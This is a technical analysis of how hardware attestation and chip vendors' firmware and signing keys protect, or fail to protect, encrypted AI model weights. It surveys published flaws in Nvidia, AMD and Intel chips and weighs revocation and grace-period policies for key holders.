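Nvidia has disclosed at least one serious flaw in the firmware checks of its GPUs. MITRE's *CVE-2021-23201*, published on 20 November 2021, describes a vulnerability in an internal microcontroller that could let a user with elevated privileges generate firmware that the chip accepts as valid. It affects the Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing generations and several Tegra chips, and Nvidia rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. The entry classifies the weakness as use of a risky cryptographic primitive. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2021) lists Ampere, the generation after Turing, as unaffected.

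In February 2022 Nvidia changed the description, according to the change history in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. In the new wording, the attacker generates valid firmware by finding, exploiting and loading vulnerable firmware. This suggests the attack began with a flawed image that the chip already accepted, perhaps because Nvidia had signed it. The records don't show whether the fault was in the boot ROM or whether it exposed any identity keys.

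None of these GPUs has a confidential mode, which Nvidia introduced with Hopper, so the flaw did not endanger locked weights. But it persisted through four successive generations, so a key holder can't assume that a flaw in one generation will be gone in the next.

### Excluding a generation, and the cost

A key holder should exclude an affected GPU based on its certificates rather than its report. A thief with the GPU's identity key can put any firmware version or measurement in a report, but he can't alter the certificates above that key, because Nvidia signed them. The H100's chain includes a certificate for the chip model, so a verifier can reject every chain that contains it. AMD uses a different root key for each Zen generation of its processors, so a verifier can stop accepting the roots of the affected generations.

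Refusing Zen 1 and Zen 2 excludes no additional servers if the policy already requires SEV-SNP, which AMD introduced with Zen 3. Refusing Zen 3 excludes every server of that generation, including those that nobody has attacked, because a verifier can't distinguish them from compromised ones. Refusing a GPU generation would have the same effect. A customer running a licensed model on excluded GPUs could not get the key again after a restart, and would have to buy newer accelerators or give up the model. The key holder would lose that customer's business in the meantime, and could not recover any weights that had already leaked.

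Flaws can also be found long after a chip goes on sale, while many people still depend on it. The iPhone 11, which contains the A13, was still receiving new versions of Apple's operating system when Paradigm Shift published its attack. A developer whose customers all use one generation of GPU could have to choose between cutting them all off and releasing keys to chips it can no longer verify. It would be better for the licence to specify, before any flaw appears, when the developer may refuse a chip model and who pays for the replacements.

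## Refusing old firmware and revoking broken chips

A vendor can usually fix a flaw outside the boot ROM by releasing new firmware, but the fix protects a key holder only if chips stop running the old version. A signature proves who made the firmware, not that it is current. In a rollback, someone loads an older, validly signed version to bring back a flaw the vendor has fixed. A host can do this to its own servers at any time.

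### The 2019 study of AMD's encrypted virtual machines

AMD's first encrypted virtual machines, on its Zen 1 server processors, had no defence against rollback. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, exploited a flaw in the security processor's firmware signature check to run altered firmware on it. An attacker had to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. This required physical access, except on some boards where the manufacturer's ordinary update tool could do it remotely.

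The altered firmware let the researchers copy the Chip Endorsement Key, AMD's name for the device identity key, from three processors. With one of these keys, a cloud provider could pass off an ordinary computer as a protected AMD server, and the customer would send it the key to their encrypted disk. An administrator could also steal data from a server that had no flaw. AMD's design let a provider move a running virtual machine by encrypting its memory for the destination server, and anyone with a key stolen from any AMD server could pose as the destination and decrypt the memory.

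AMD had already fixed the signature check when the study appeared, but an attacker could reinstall the flawed firmware on a fully updated server because the boot ROM accepted every version that AMD had signed. The Chip Endorsement Key also stayed the same for the life of the processor, so a key stolen before an update still worked afterwards. Customers could require a minimum version, but the firmware itself enforced this requirement, and altered firmware could report any version.

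AMD told the researchers that it could blow fuses to change the key that checks firmware signatures, which would make a chip reject everything signed with the old key. The researchers examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Even if it had, customers could not have confirmed that a particular server had been changed, and the stolen keys would have remained valid.

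### A version counter in fuses

A chip can refuse old firmware without outside help if it keeps a version counter in fuses. A fuse is a bit that the chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

1. The vendor puts a security version number in each firmware image, in the part that the signature covers. It raises the number when a release fixes a security flaw.
2. At start-up, the boot ROM verifies the signature and compares the image's number with the number of blown fuses.
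3. If the image's number is lower, the ROM refuses to run it.
4. Once newer firmware has started successfully, the chip blows more fuses until the count matches the new number. It will never accept the older versions again.

The last step prevents operators from going back to the old firmware if the new version turns out to be unreliable. It also has no effect until someone installs the update, and a host that wants to exploit the old version will not install it. A remote key holder can't see the fuses, so it needs evidence of the firmware version that the host cannot fake.

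### Keys that depend on the version

Buhren and colleagues proposed making the Chip Endorsement Key depend on the firmware version. Their design resembles DICE, but each stage's secret depends on its firmware's version number instead of a measurement. AMD's server would repeat the calculation to issue a separate certificate for each combination of versions, so AMD would have to keep a copy of every chip's fused secret. A key stolen from flawed firmware would match only the certificate for that version, and the customer could refuse that certificate.

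AMD's SEV-SNP uses a similar idea in its signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. It uses the hash chain described in the previous section, which runs from a starting secret down through the version numbers. A chip running version 8 can therefore sign as version 7, but a thief who uses a flaw in version 7 to copy its secret can't sign as version 8. AMD deliberately allowed chips to sign as older versions. According to enclaive, a confidential computing company, this lets an updated machine recover secrets that it protected under the previous version. It doesn't harm a key holder, because understating the version only makes a refusal more likely.

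*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how SEV-SNP links the chains for its components. The bootloader comes first, then the virtual machine firmware, then the microcode, and each component's secret starts the next chain. Someone who steals the secret for bootloader version 7 can compute the keys for any firmware and microcode version used with it. A key holder that sets a minimum version only for the firmware would accept those keys, so it needs a minimum for every component.

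#### Going back to old firmware to steal the starting secret

Shen and Qin also bypassed the whole scheme on Zen 3. They used a firmware decryption flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor of a chip with outdated firmware, and then extracted the starting secret. AMD had stopped later code from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly stopped it from writing to them.

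The attacker must control the host's software and be able to replace the motherboard's firmware, but doesn't need physical access. The attacker can then sign as any firmware version, as in the 2021 voltage attack, which did require opening the server. Shen and Qin reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a security brief on the first part. A verifier can see only that the processor is from the Zen 3 generation.

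The version-bound key worked as AMD designed it, since no old version could derive a newer version's key. However, the attackers could still start the old firmware and attack the underlying secret. A key holder should therefore want a chip with both defences, and should ask the vendor about the fuse counter even when the attestation report lists a version that seems trustworthy.

### How Intel renews trust after a flaw

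After a vendor fixes a flaw, verifiers need to know which versions to stop accepting. Intel calls its procedure trusted computing base recovery. The trusted computing base is all the components that a TEE's security depends on. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the procedure works for SGX and TDX.

1. On the day that Intel discloses a flaw, it publishes new reference data, which define the component versions that now count as current. It also issues new certificates for the PCKs, the keys that vouch for each machine's attestation keys.
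2. Operators install the fix. Some fixes take effect while the server is running. Others need new BIOS, the motherboard's start-up firmware, and a restart.
3. Verifiers that use the new data rate a repaired server UpToDate and an unrepaired one OutOfDate.
4. Twelve months after disclosure, Intel makes the new data the default.

Intel disclosed its 21st recovery, which concerns only TDX, on 10 February 2026, but the data for it become the default only on 10 February 2027. In October 2026, a verifier with default settings would still give the top rating to a TDX server without February's fixes. A key holder can avoid this by asking Intel's service for the "early" data. If two recoveries fall within the same year, Intel also lets a verifier request the data for a specific one by number.

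Intel says an immediate change of status could deny service to a large share of an application's users. That is a good reason for a grace period, but key holders can choose their own instead of using Intel's default, which is the same length for everyone. Intel's hosted verification service returns a machine's status, the date of its component versions and any outstanding security advisories, and Intel suggests that customers compare the date with a grace period they find acceptable.

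Intel also describes a simpler method, in which an operator downloads the old reference data the day before the new data appear and keeps using them until its servers are ready, or until the old data expire. This is convenient for a company checking its own machines, but risky for a key holder checking someone else's. Old reference data, like old firmware, have a valid signature, so a host that supplies the data can give itself a grace period. The key holder should download the reference data directly from Intel.

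Intel's data can also be wrong. Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, explained in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the early data for one recovery in 2025 listed a BIOS update as required when a lighter update should have been enough. For a time, Intel's verification library could also omit some advisories from its list, although it reported the correct status. A policy that checked only the advisory list could have accepted a vulnerable machine.

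After general support for a processor ends, Intel may offer further updates for a fee. Once all support ends, Intel stops assessing the processor for vulnerabilities, and from the next recovery, checks against the newest data no longer return a positive result. A licence to run a model on such servers should end before all support does.

### What SGX.Fail found in 2022

In 2022, Intel's attestation service determined when unpatched SGX machines stopped being trusted, and *SGX.Fail* measured the effect on applications.

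Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues collected BIOS updates from six manufacturers and looked for the fixes to six serious SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to cover half of its affected products. HP was the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125. These figures understate the delay because they count only products that eventually received a fix. They also leave out the time owners took to install an update once it was available.

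On 9 August 2022 researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that lets an administrator read an enclave's memory, including the machine's attestation key. Intel planned to enforce the fix by 7 March 2023. Two months after the disclosure, attack code was public, but vulnerable machines still had the status TRUSTED.

The team tested this on Secret Network, the blockchain whose computers all share one master key. They bought an affected server and followed the ordinary instructions for joining. The network checked the server's attestation and sent it the master key. The team then extracted the key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began offering private contracts in 2020. They decrypted only their own transactions.

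According to the study's website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers notified Secret Network's developers on 1 October. On 4 October, 56 days after the public disclosure, the developers stopped all new registrations by revoking their own credential with Intel's service. Intel brought its recovery forward to 29 November, though some popular servers had to wait until January 2023.

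Stopping registrations kept out new nodes but could not take the master key back from nodes that already had it. Joining the network had required only a suitable PC and no expertise, and a member could extract the key from its stored copy months or years later. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. The true exposure could be larger, because an attacker could have obtained the key without leaving a record on the blockchain. The team could not determine whether anyone had obtained the key in either way. Secret Network began work on replacing the master key, which would protect only future transactions. A model's developer is in a worse position, because a new encryption key does not protect against someone who already has the weights.

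### Revoking individual chips

Vendors can also withdraw trust from a single chip by revoking its certificate. Nvidia's service answers queries about each certificate, while AMD provides a revocation list for verifiers to download, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). Neither method helps until the vendor learns that a key has been stolen. Buhren and colleagues reported the three keys they extracted so that AMD could revoke them, but a thief would not report a stolen key.

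If a key holder sees the same chip identity request a decryption key from two places at once, or far more often than a server restarts, someone may have copied the chip's attestation key. However, a thief needs to obtain the decryption key only once, and can request it while the real machine is switched off. Revocation is therefore likely to come after the weights have been stolen, and protects the next model rather than the current one.

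Revocation works even less well when a flaw affects a whole generation of chips, such as the one Shen and Qin exploited. AMD would have to revoke every Zen 3 server processor or let the key holder decide whether to exclude them.

If a flaw exposes only a key bound to a firmware version, the vendor can revoke that version without revoking the chips. Buhren and colleagues suggested that AMD's server could stop issuing certificates for flawed versions. The host could still use certificates it had already downloaded, so the key holder also has to enforce its own minimum version.

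### A 60-day grace period for 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer's customers run its model on 10,000 accelerators. The vendor discloses a flaw that lets a host read the weights, and releases fixed firmware the same day. The operators test the fix for 10 days and then update 200 accelerators a day, finishing on day 60. Each accelerator has to request the decryption key every day, and the key holder accepts any genuine accelerator of the right type.

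All 10,000 accelerators are vulnerable during the 10 days of testing, which makes 100,000 accelerator-days. Over the next 50 days, the number of vulnerable accelerators falls steadily to zero, averaging 5,000, which adds 250,000. With an immediate cut-off, customers lose these 350,000 accelerator-days of service, about 58% of the two months' total. With a 60-day grace period, they lose no service, but the key holder makes about 350,000 releases to vulnerable accelerators. If each release carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of theft, the chance of losing the weights would be about 30%.

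Assuming independence is unrealistic because thefts depend on who controls the machines. Every accelerator receives the same weights, so a dishonest operator needs only one. It can also choose to update last, so it makes no difference how quickly the honest operators update. An outsider with the encrypted files can buy one accelerator, leave it unpatched and request the key on any of the 60 days.

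A compromise is to give the grace period only to accelerators that were already running the model. The key holder immediately refuses new accelerators that haven't been updated, and gives the next model only to updated ones. Cutting off an operator whose accelerators already hold the weights achieves less than refusing one that doesn't have them, because the first operator may be able to exploit the flaw on the day of disclosure, before any refusal reaches it.

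| | Immediate cut-off | 60 days for every chip | 60 days for existing chips and current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-days of service lost | 350,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases to existing, unpatched accelerators | 0 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Days on which a newly bought, unpatched accelerator can get the key | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Can unpatched accelerators get the next model? | No | Yes | No |

The compromise is the best general rule, with two adjustments. If attack code is public and the key holder doesn't trust a particular host, the key holder should cut that host off immediately and accept the lost business. Otherwise, the length of the grace period should depend on when the fix reaches the server's owner. In the SGX survey, a 60-day grace period would have left owners barely a week after the typical manufacturer had released the fix for half of its products.

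Attackers can also exploit a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. The discoverers of ÆPIC Leak told Intel about it on 5 December 2021, eight months before it became public, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. Some manufacturers shipped fixes for SGX flaws before the disclosure date. A licence that requires operators to install firmware updates promptly, whether or not the vendor has explained them, would shorten the vulnerable period without a grace period.

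### What Nvidia documents

Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list the firmware versions that confidential mode needs. The minimum VBIOS version for the H100 and H200 begins 96.00.D9.00. Two other Hopper models have lower minimums: 96.00.D0.00.06 for the H20 and 96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800. A key holder therefore needs a separate minimum for each model, because a single minimum low enough for the H800 would admit outdated firmware on an H100. For the Blackwell B200, the listed version begins 97.00.C5.00. The notes also specify which versions of Nvidia's verification software to use.

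The feature works at these versions, but Nvidia doesn't present them as the oldest versions free of known flaws. A key holder can start by requiring them but should require newer versions whenever Nvidia publishes a security fix.

In those notes, Nvidia doesn't say whether a GPU can load older signed firmware, whether it stores a version counter in fuses, or how soon after a disclosure Nvidia withdraws the reference values for a flawed version. The H100's attestation key depends on its firmware, but a GPU rolled back to an older version can still produce a valid report for it.

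Until Nvidia answers these questions, a key holder should assume that a host can load any VBIOS that Nvidia has ever signed for that GPU. The key holder can test part of this on its own GPU by trying to install an older signed version and, if the GPU accepts it, checking whether Nvidia's hosted verifier still approves the GPU.

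## What each of the chip vendor's signing keys could open

A host that puts old firmware on a GPU relies on a genuine Nvidia signature, but someone who controlled Nvidia's signing keys could make new signatures for firmware that Nvidia never wrote or for chips that don't exist. A vendor keeps many keys in different places and uses them for different jobs, so the damage from losing one depends on which one it is.

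The vendor has five powers that matter when a key holder releases the key to model weights: it certifies device identities, signs firmware, signs reference values, runs the revocation and verification services, and handles the secrets that go into each chip at the factory. A thief will probably gain only one of these powers, but a government that can give the company orders could use all five.

### What an attacker could do with each power

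**Certifying device identities.** An attacker with a certifying key doesn't need a chip. He can generate a key pair on a laptop, sign a certificate identifying it as an H100's, and then sign any attestation report he likes. A key holder who accepts every genuine chip can't detect the forgery, because the signature on the certificate is valid. A list of approved chips helps only if it records each chip's public key. Otherwise the attacker can issue a certificate that pairs a listed chip's identifier with his own public key, and it will match the list. Recording public keys is easy for the H100, whose device identity key never changes. AMD's signing key changes with the firmware version, so the key holder needs a new entry after every update and has to trust AMD's certification of the new key.

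On Blackwell, as Asad and Grunseid describe, the verifier needs both an Intel report and an Nvidia report. Requiring both stops an outsider who can forge a GPU identity but has no genuine processor. It doesn't stop a host that has either vendor's certifying key, because the host can use that key in the same way as one extracted from that vendor's chips.

**Handling device secrets.** Anyone at the vendor or the factory who keeps a copy of a chip's private key can impersonate the chip perfectly, because the copy matches the chip's listed public key and its original certificate. AMD's certificate server issues a certificate for a given processor at whatever firmware versions the request names, including versions that AMD wrote after selling the chip. The server must therefore be able to calculate the processor's public key for those versions, which implies that AMD keeps the chip's secret or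 something equivalent. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published whether an H100 generates its own device identity key, or whether any copy survives outside the chip.

An attacker with the **firmware-signing key** can make genuine chips run firmware that copies out the weights. The attacker has to load the firmware onto each chip, so the key is most useful to a host. According to Gu and colleagues, a hostile host can flash the GPU's VBIOS and update its firmware, so the host needs no special equipment. Anyone else has to buy a chip or break into a server.

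**Signing reference values.** The key that signs reference values is of little use to an attacker alone. He could publish a file that lists altered firmware as approved, but genuine chips would not run that firmware unless he could also sign it or had found a flaw in the boot ROM. If he also has the firmware signing key, he can make altered firmware that runs and passes attestation. He would give it a new, higher version number so that the file did not conflict with any the key holder had archived. A policy that sets only a minimum version would accept the firmware, but one that names each approved version would reject it until someone had looked into where the new version came from.

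**Running the revocation and verification services.** Anyone with the key that signs the hosted verifier's tokens can approve a machine that failed, or no machine at all. The holder of the weights' decryption key can avoid this by checking the raw evidence itself, but that doesn't protect it from a vendor that knows of a stolen key and keeps answering "good". The vendor can also declare honest chips revoked. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that regulators could one day locate chips in export-controlled countries and deactivate them. A release policy that requires a fresh "good" already gives the vendor a similar power, since it could stop a customer's model at its next restart by changing one answer.

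| Power | What a thief or a compelled vendor could do | Reach | Could the key holder notice? | What check still stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying device identities | Certify a fake chip and sign any report for it | Every release that accepts the vendor's root, or one chip model if the key is lower in the chain | Yes, if its list records public keys | The list; an outsider also needs the other vendor's genuine chip |
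| Handling device secrets | Impersonate a real, listed chip; open packages encrypted to it in advance | Every chip whose secret someone copied | Hardly ever; perhaps two requests from one chip at once | None that uses cryptography |
| Signing firmware | Run firmware that leaks weights on genuine chips | Every chip that trusts the key, once someone loads the firmware | Usually, because the measurements change | Reference values |
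| Signing reference values | Make altered firmware look approved | Every verifier that accepts the file | Yes, if it approves exact versions | The chip's own check of the firmware signature |
| Running the services | Approve a failed machine, hide a revocation or cut off honest chips | Every customer of the service | Yes for a false approval; no for a hidden revocation | The key holder's own check of the raw evidence |

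### When bad firmware shows in the measurements

A thief with a stolen firmware signing key can get altered firmware to run, because the chip requires only a valid vendor signature before it runs an image. But the key holder also receives a measurement of the firmware, which the thief can't control. An altered image has a different hash from the approved one, so the key holder refuses to release the key to the weights. On a chip with layered identity, the attestation key changes too.

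The thief can't fix this by adjusting his image until its hash matches, as long as the hash function is sound. He would need the reference-value key or one of several other ways around the measurement.

The altered firmware may be the code that does the measuring. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware under secure boot attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own properties, much as a compiler can conceal its own Trojan. How much it can hide depends on which code measures it. If the boot ROM hashes the first image, that image can't change its own measurement, though it may report false measurements for everything that loads after it. Nvidia hasn't documented which steps the ROM performs on the H100. If updatable firmware on the Secure Processor can use the device identity key, altered firmware could use that key to certify a substitute attestation key and then report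 any measurement. A stolen firmware key would then be almost as useful as a stolen identity key.

Some code also loads after the measurement or outside it. For example, processor microcode can load while the operating system is running. AMD's flawed check of microcode signatures is the clearest published example of the resulting risk.

A host could also run the altered firmware just long enough to copy a secret out of the chip, then reinstall the approved version before asking for the weights. Shen and Qin did something close to this on Zen 3 with old firmware that AMD had signed. The attack requires firmware that can reach the chip's long-lived secrets, so a chip can prevent it by hiding them before any updatable code runs.

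Only the vendor can use the last route. It can put the leak in an official release, sign that release as usual and publish matching reference values. Every check then passes on every customer's machine, and the key holder has no discrepancy to find.

### Five cases in which signing failed

#### AMD's microcode check

Each AMD microcode patch carries a signature and a copy of AMD's public key. The processor stores only a hash of that key. It checks that the key in the patch has the same hash, then uses the key to verify the patch's signature.

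*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) relays Google researchers' finding that the weak part of AMD's microcode signature check was its hash. AMD had used CMAC, which is meant for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different input with the same output. Every Zen processor needs the same key to carry out the check, so extracting it from one chip exposes all the others. The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 chip was an example printed in a standard from NIST, the US standards agency, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4.

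They then generated their own public keys with the same hash as AMD's. They also produced an altered patch with the same signature as a message AMD had signed. They never needed AMD's private key.

AMD rated the flaw (CVE-2024-56161) 7.2 out of 10 and said that someone with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP's protection of a confidential virtual machine. Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December. The two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, but the motherboard maker ASUS had already revealed it in January by mentioning the fix on a download page. Google published its tools on 5 March. AMD did not add Zen 5 to the affected products until 7 April.

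The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. Because the old check lets bad microcode in, AMD also updates the security processor, so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load a tampered patch. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* warns that the firmware update Linux distributions ship doesn't fix the flaw. It only lets the machine attest to the fix, which comes in a BIOS update from the server's manufacturer.

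A key holder can check for the repair in the attestation report. AMD lists a minimum SNP firmware version of 24 for Zen 3 servers and 23 for the main Zen 4 servers. An unpatched machine can't easily claim those versions, because AMD's signing key depends on the version, but the Shen and Qin attack removes that assurance on Zen 3. TechSpot notes that the malicious microcode disappears when the machine loses power, so looking for it afterwards won't work. *The Angry Path to Zen*, a later conference talk by Kollenda, shows that unpatched systems still accept home-made microcode.

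#### Intel's SGX root provisioning key

On 26 August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted an SGX "Root Provisioning Key" from an Intel processor. He said that this key and a second one he had together represented the root of trust for SGX. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* describes about seven years of his work on the protected areas of Intel's chips, including a debugging mode that Intel reserves for hardware developers under contract.

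Three days later Intel (2024) replied that he had physical access to the machine, that it lacked current mitigations, and that its manufacturer had not locked the firmware memory as Intel recommends. The flaws he used dated back as far as 2017 and affect four chip families, of which only Gemini Lake and its refresh, both low-cost PC processors, support SGX. Intel also said that the key was still encrypted and, even if decrypted, would apply only to that machine.

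Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* independently reached the same conclusion. The fused keys are further encrypted with the 128-bit Global Wrapping Key, which is built into the processor's circuits. Ermolov acknowledged that he did not have this key. But CyberMaterial reported that he claimed every chip of the same microarchitecture shares it and was optimistic about getting it.

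On 31 March 2026 he posted that he had extracted it. Intel (2026) again said that the problem was limited to Gemini Lake and that TDX was unaffected. Intel also said it would update its attestation service to refer to an existing security advisory for the affected chips, and later described the first of these changes as "informational".

If Ermolov's claim is correct, Intel's 2024 argument that encryption protected the fused key therefore held for 19 months. Another point in Intel's answer still holds. The fused key differs from chip to chip, so an attacker has to get into each processor before the shared wrapping key is useful. That limits how many chip identities an attacker can steal, but it does little for a key holder who accepts any genuine chip of that type, because a single extraction defeats that policy.

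No sensible developer would release valuable weights to a Celeron, but the case has implications for design. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, concludes from it that hardware roots of trust stay secure for only a limited time, while acknowledging that nobody has shown the same attack on current server processors. It is reasonable to plan for that limit, though going from a neglected consumer chip to a Xeon is still a large leap.

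#### MSI, PKfail and Nvidia's certificates

The other three cases concern ordinary PCs, and none of them exposed a key that signs attestation reports.

In spring 2023 a ransomware gang stole data from the PC maker MSI and published it when MSI didn't pay. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, found that the data included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, covering more than a hundred MSI products. Boot Guard makes an Intel machine check the start-up firmware's signature against a key that the manufacturer has fixed in fuses. Intel said that MSI had generated the keys and that they were not Intel's own. Anyone can still use the published keys to sign firmware that the affected machines will accept, and the fuses can't be changed.

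In July 2024, Binarly disclosed PKfail, a flaw in hundreds of device models that had been sold with a test key as their Platform Key. The Platform Key is the top key in Secure Boot, which controls what software a PC may start. The test key came from a firmware supplier, and its certificate was marked "DO NOT TRUST". Manufacturers were supposed to replace the test key with their own but had not, and its private half had appeared in a public code repository. Unlike Boot Guard's fuses, the Platform Key can be replaced by a firmware update.

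In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and published two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed under old certificates, and criminals were soon using the stolen ones to sign malware. These certificates were for signing Nvidia's Windows software. As far as is publicly known, the group didn't get the keys used to sign GPU firmware or certify devices.

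| Case | What kind of failure | Whose key | Did it touch a root? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia certificates, 2022 | Theft | Nvidia's, for Windows software | No | Malware with a valid Nvidia signature |
| MSI Boot Guard, 2023 | Theft | A PC maker's | Yes, for MSI's machines; not Intel's | No revocation on machines already sold |
| PKfail, 2024 | Process error, then a leak | A firmware supplier's test key | Yes, for Secure Boot on those PCs | Firmware updates from each manufacturer |
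| AMD microcode, disclosed 2025 | Design error | None stolen | Attackers could bypass AMD's signing key | Protection of virtual machines lost on Zen 1 to Zen 5 until patched |
| Intel SGX, 2024 and 2026 | Extraction by a researcher, from a chip with known flaws | Intel's, in one chip line | Yes, the fused root keys of that line | Forged identities conceivable for Gemini Lake |

### One company's keys, or many separate ones

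The vendor can be called a single point of failure because every check a key holder runs depends on trusting that company. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes Nvidia's attestation as strong but dependent on trust in the vendor's key hierarchy. It proposes recognising a card without any vendor key, from the timing of its memory and its place on the network. This method might tell a key holder which card is answering, but it can't replace a signed measurement of the card's firmware.

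AMD's microcode flaw is the best evidence that separate keys can't contain an error in shared code. AMD has a separate root key for each Zen generation, which should limit the damage from losing one key to a single generation. But the faulty check affected all five generations, because they had all inherited the same method, and at least four of them the same constant. Baker and colleagues give reasons to expect more such errors. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies, and Nvidia's statement that it had no bug bounty programme.

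The opposing argument is that vendors organise their keys so that they can recover from losing one. A root key can stay offline because it signs only a few certificates for the keys below it, so an intruder in the company's network cannot reach it. If the intruder steals a lower key, the vendor revokes that key's certificate and uses the root key to certify a replacement. Separate keys for each chip model limit the damage further. None of the five cases involved the theft of a chip vendor's root certificate key, and no such theft has become public despite several years of determined intrusions.

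A vendor can keep its root key offline, but not the key that certifies devices. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, or roughly 4,000 to 5,500 a day. If each needs a certificate, some key has to be available to factory systems every day. The offline root key protects the vendor's ability to recover if that key is stolen, but doesn't prevent the theft.

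Recovery would also be disruptive. Revoking the stolen key's certificate would invalidate every genuine chip it had certified, since a verifier can't tell the vendor's signatures from the thief's. The chips' own private keys would still be secret, so the vendor could issue new certificates without touching the hardware if it had a reliable record of which public keys were real. Until then, customers with strict key holders couldn't start their models.

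A stolen firmware signing key is harder to replace, because the chip has to be made to reject it. AMD told Buhren and his colleagues that it could do this by blowing fuses in the chip. MSI's customers had no way to do this. Copied device secrets are worse still, because the only fix is a new chip.

"Single point of failure" overstates the danger from one stolen key if the key holder has prepared. A list of public keys blocks fake chips, measurements usually expose altered firmware, and a local verifier ignores forged tokens. Someone who steals a batch of device secrets gets past all of these defences, but can only impersonate those particular chips. The phrase is accurate for a key holder who has none of these defences because they accept any genuine chip, set only minimum versions and rely on the vendor's hosted verdict. It is also accurate for every key holder if the attacker is the vendor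 or can command it.

Two of the five cases, AMD's and Intel's, directly concerned confidential computing. In both, researchers took apart products already on sale, and nobody broke into the vendor, so spending more on vaults would not have prevented either case. This suggests that a key holder should worry less about break-ins at the vendor than about the vendor's engineering, which the key holder cannot audit.

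### A vendor under orders

The nearest public precedent for compelled signing is a 2016 case about an iPhone. That February, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system without the limits on guessing the passcode. Only Apple could supply it, because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. Apple refused and challenged the order. The government withdrew its request in March after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled on whether the government could compel a company to sign.

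The case shows that a government will ask, and that the company may fight the request in public. A secret order under a different law might never become public. The Ritual engineer who raised the possibility of a national security letter said he was speculating, and no published evidence shows that a government has compelled a chip vendor to sign firmware or certificates. Key holders have to plan for compelled signing without knowing whether it has happened.

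Government orders to a chip vendor would differ in how easily their results could be detected. Checking against a list of public keys would expose a certificate for a fake chip. Checking against reference values would expose altered firmware for one customer's GPUs, unless the vendor also signed false reference values. In that case, the key holder's archive would contain a signed file that matches no public release. Handing over a retained device secret leaves no evidence, so if the vendor has kept those secrets, a government would have little reason to ask for anything else. A key holder negotiating with a vendor should therefore ask about retained secrets before asking about vaults, and ask for the answer in the contract.

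An official release with a leak built in would also pass every check, and it would reach all customers at once. It is riskier to order, because the vendor's engineers would have to write the code and keep quiet about it, and any customer could find it in a copy of the firmware. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about silicon, saying that changing an existing chip's design takes several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail that many people would see. Signing a single firmware image involves far fewer people, so this protection is weaker for firmware.

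Besides the vendor's help, the government still needs the encrypted files. If they are in a data centre under its jurisdiction, it can probably order the host to cooperate too. A developer gains little by worrying about the chip vendor if its government already has legal power over it and its data centres. The problem is more serious for a developer whose chips come from another country.

### An agreement between rivals with chips from one side

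Suppose the United States and China agreed to let each other test their largest models. Each country's weights would stay locked inside Nvidia GPUs, and attestation would show both sides that the GPUs ran only the agreed tests. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain dominated by a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States. The American government could order Nvidia to leak the Chinese weights, or to sign false reports about American GPUs to hide a breach of the agreement. China could do neither with Nvidia's keys, so it would have little reason to sign the agreement.

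Baker and colleagues discuss this case in an appendix on untrusted hardware designers. They think the difficulties "may be resolvable", but offer remedies for only some. Their list touches on three of the vendor's five powers (signing firmware, signing reference values and generating keys) and on the design of the hardware itself.

The appendix calls for assurance that the chip designer doesn't abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates, and suggests secure revocation, a standard function of cryptographic systems. Revocation works if a thief has taken a signing key. It helps against the designer's own government only if someone else decides what to revoke, and the appendix doesn't settle who that would be.

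They suggest that the two sides create the reference values together by emulating a correct start-up inside a confidential computing system, so that neither has to reveal private code. But this system also runs on someone's chips, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the same appendix that such technology is secure only on hardware the checking side has other reasons to trust.

To check the hardware, Baker and colleagues propose taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scanning each layer with an electron microscope, and comparing the result with a disclosed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. In the fastest version, inspectors would use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so one complete scan could destroy 100 GPUs. At the $30,000 they cite for an H100, that is about $3 million, a small sum for a state. If the inspectors found a flaw, replacing the chips would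 cost far more. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million GPUs at $120 billion.

Scanning can also expose a malicious boot ROM, which no attestation report would reveal. But even if the silicon matches the disclosed design, the design itself could contain a backdoor, and checking a design that large for backdoors is an unsolved research problem.

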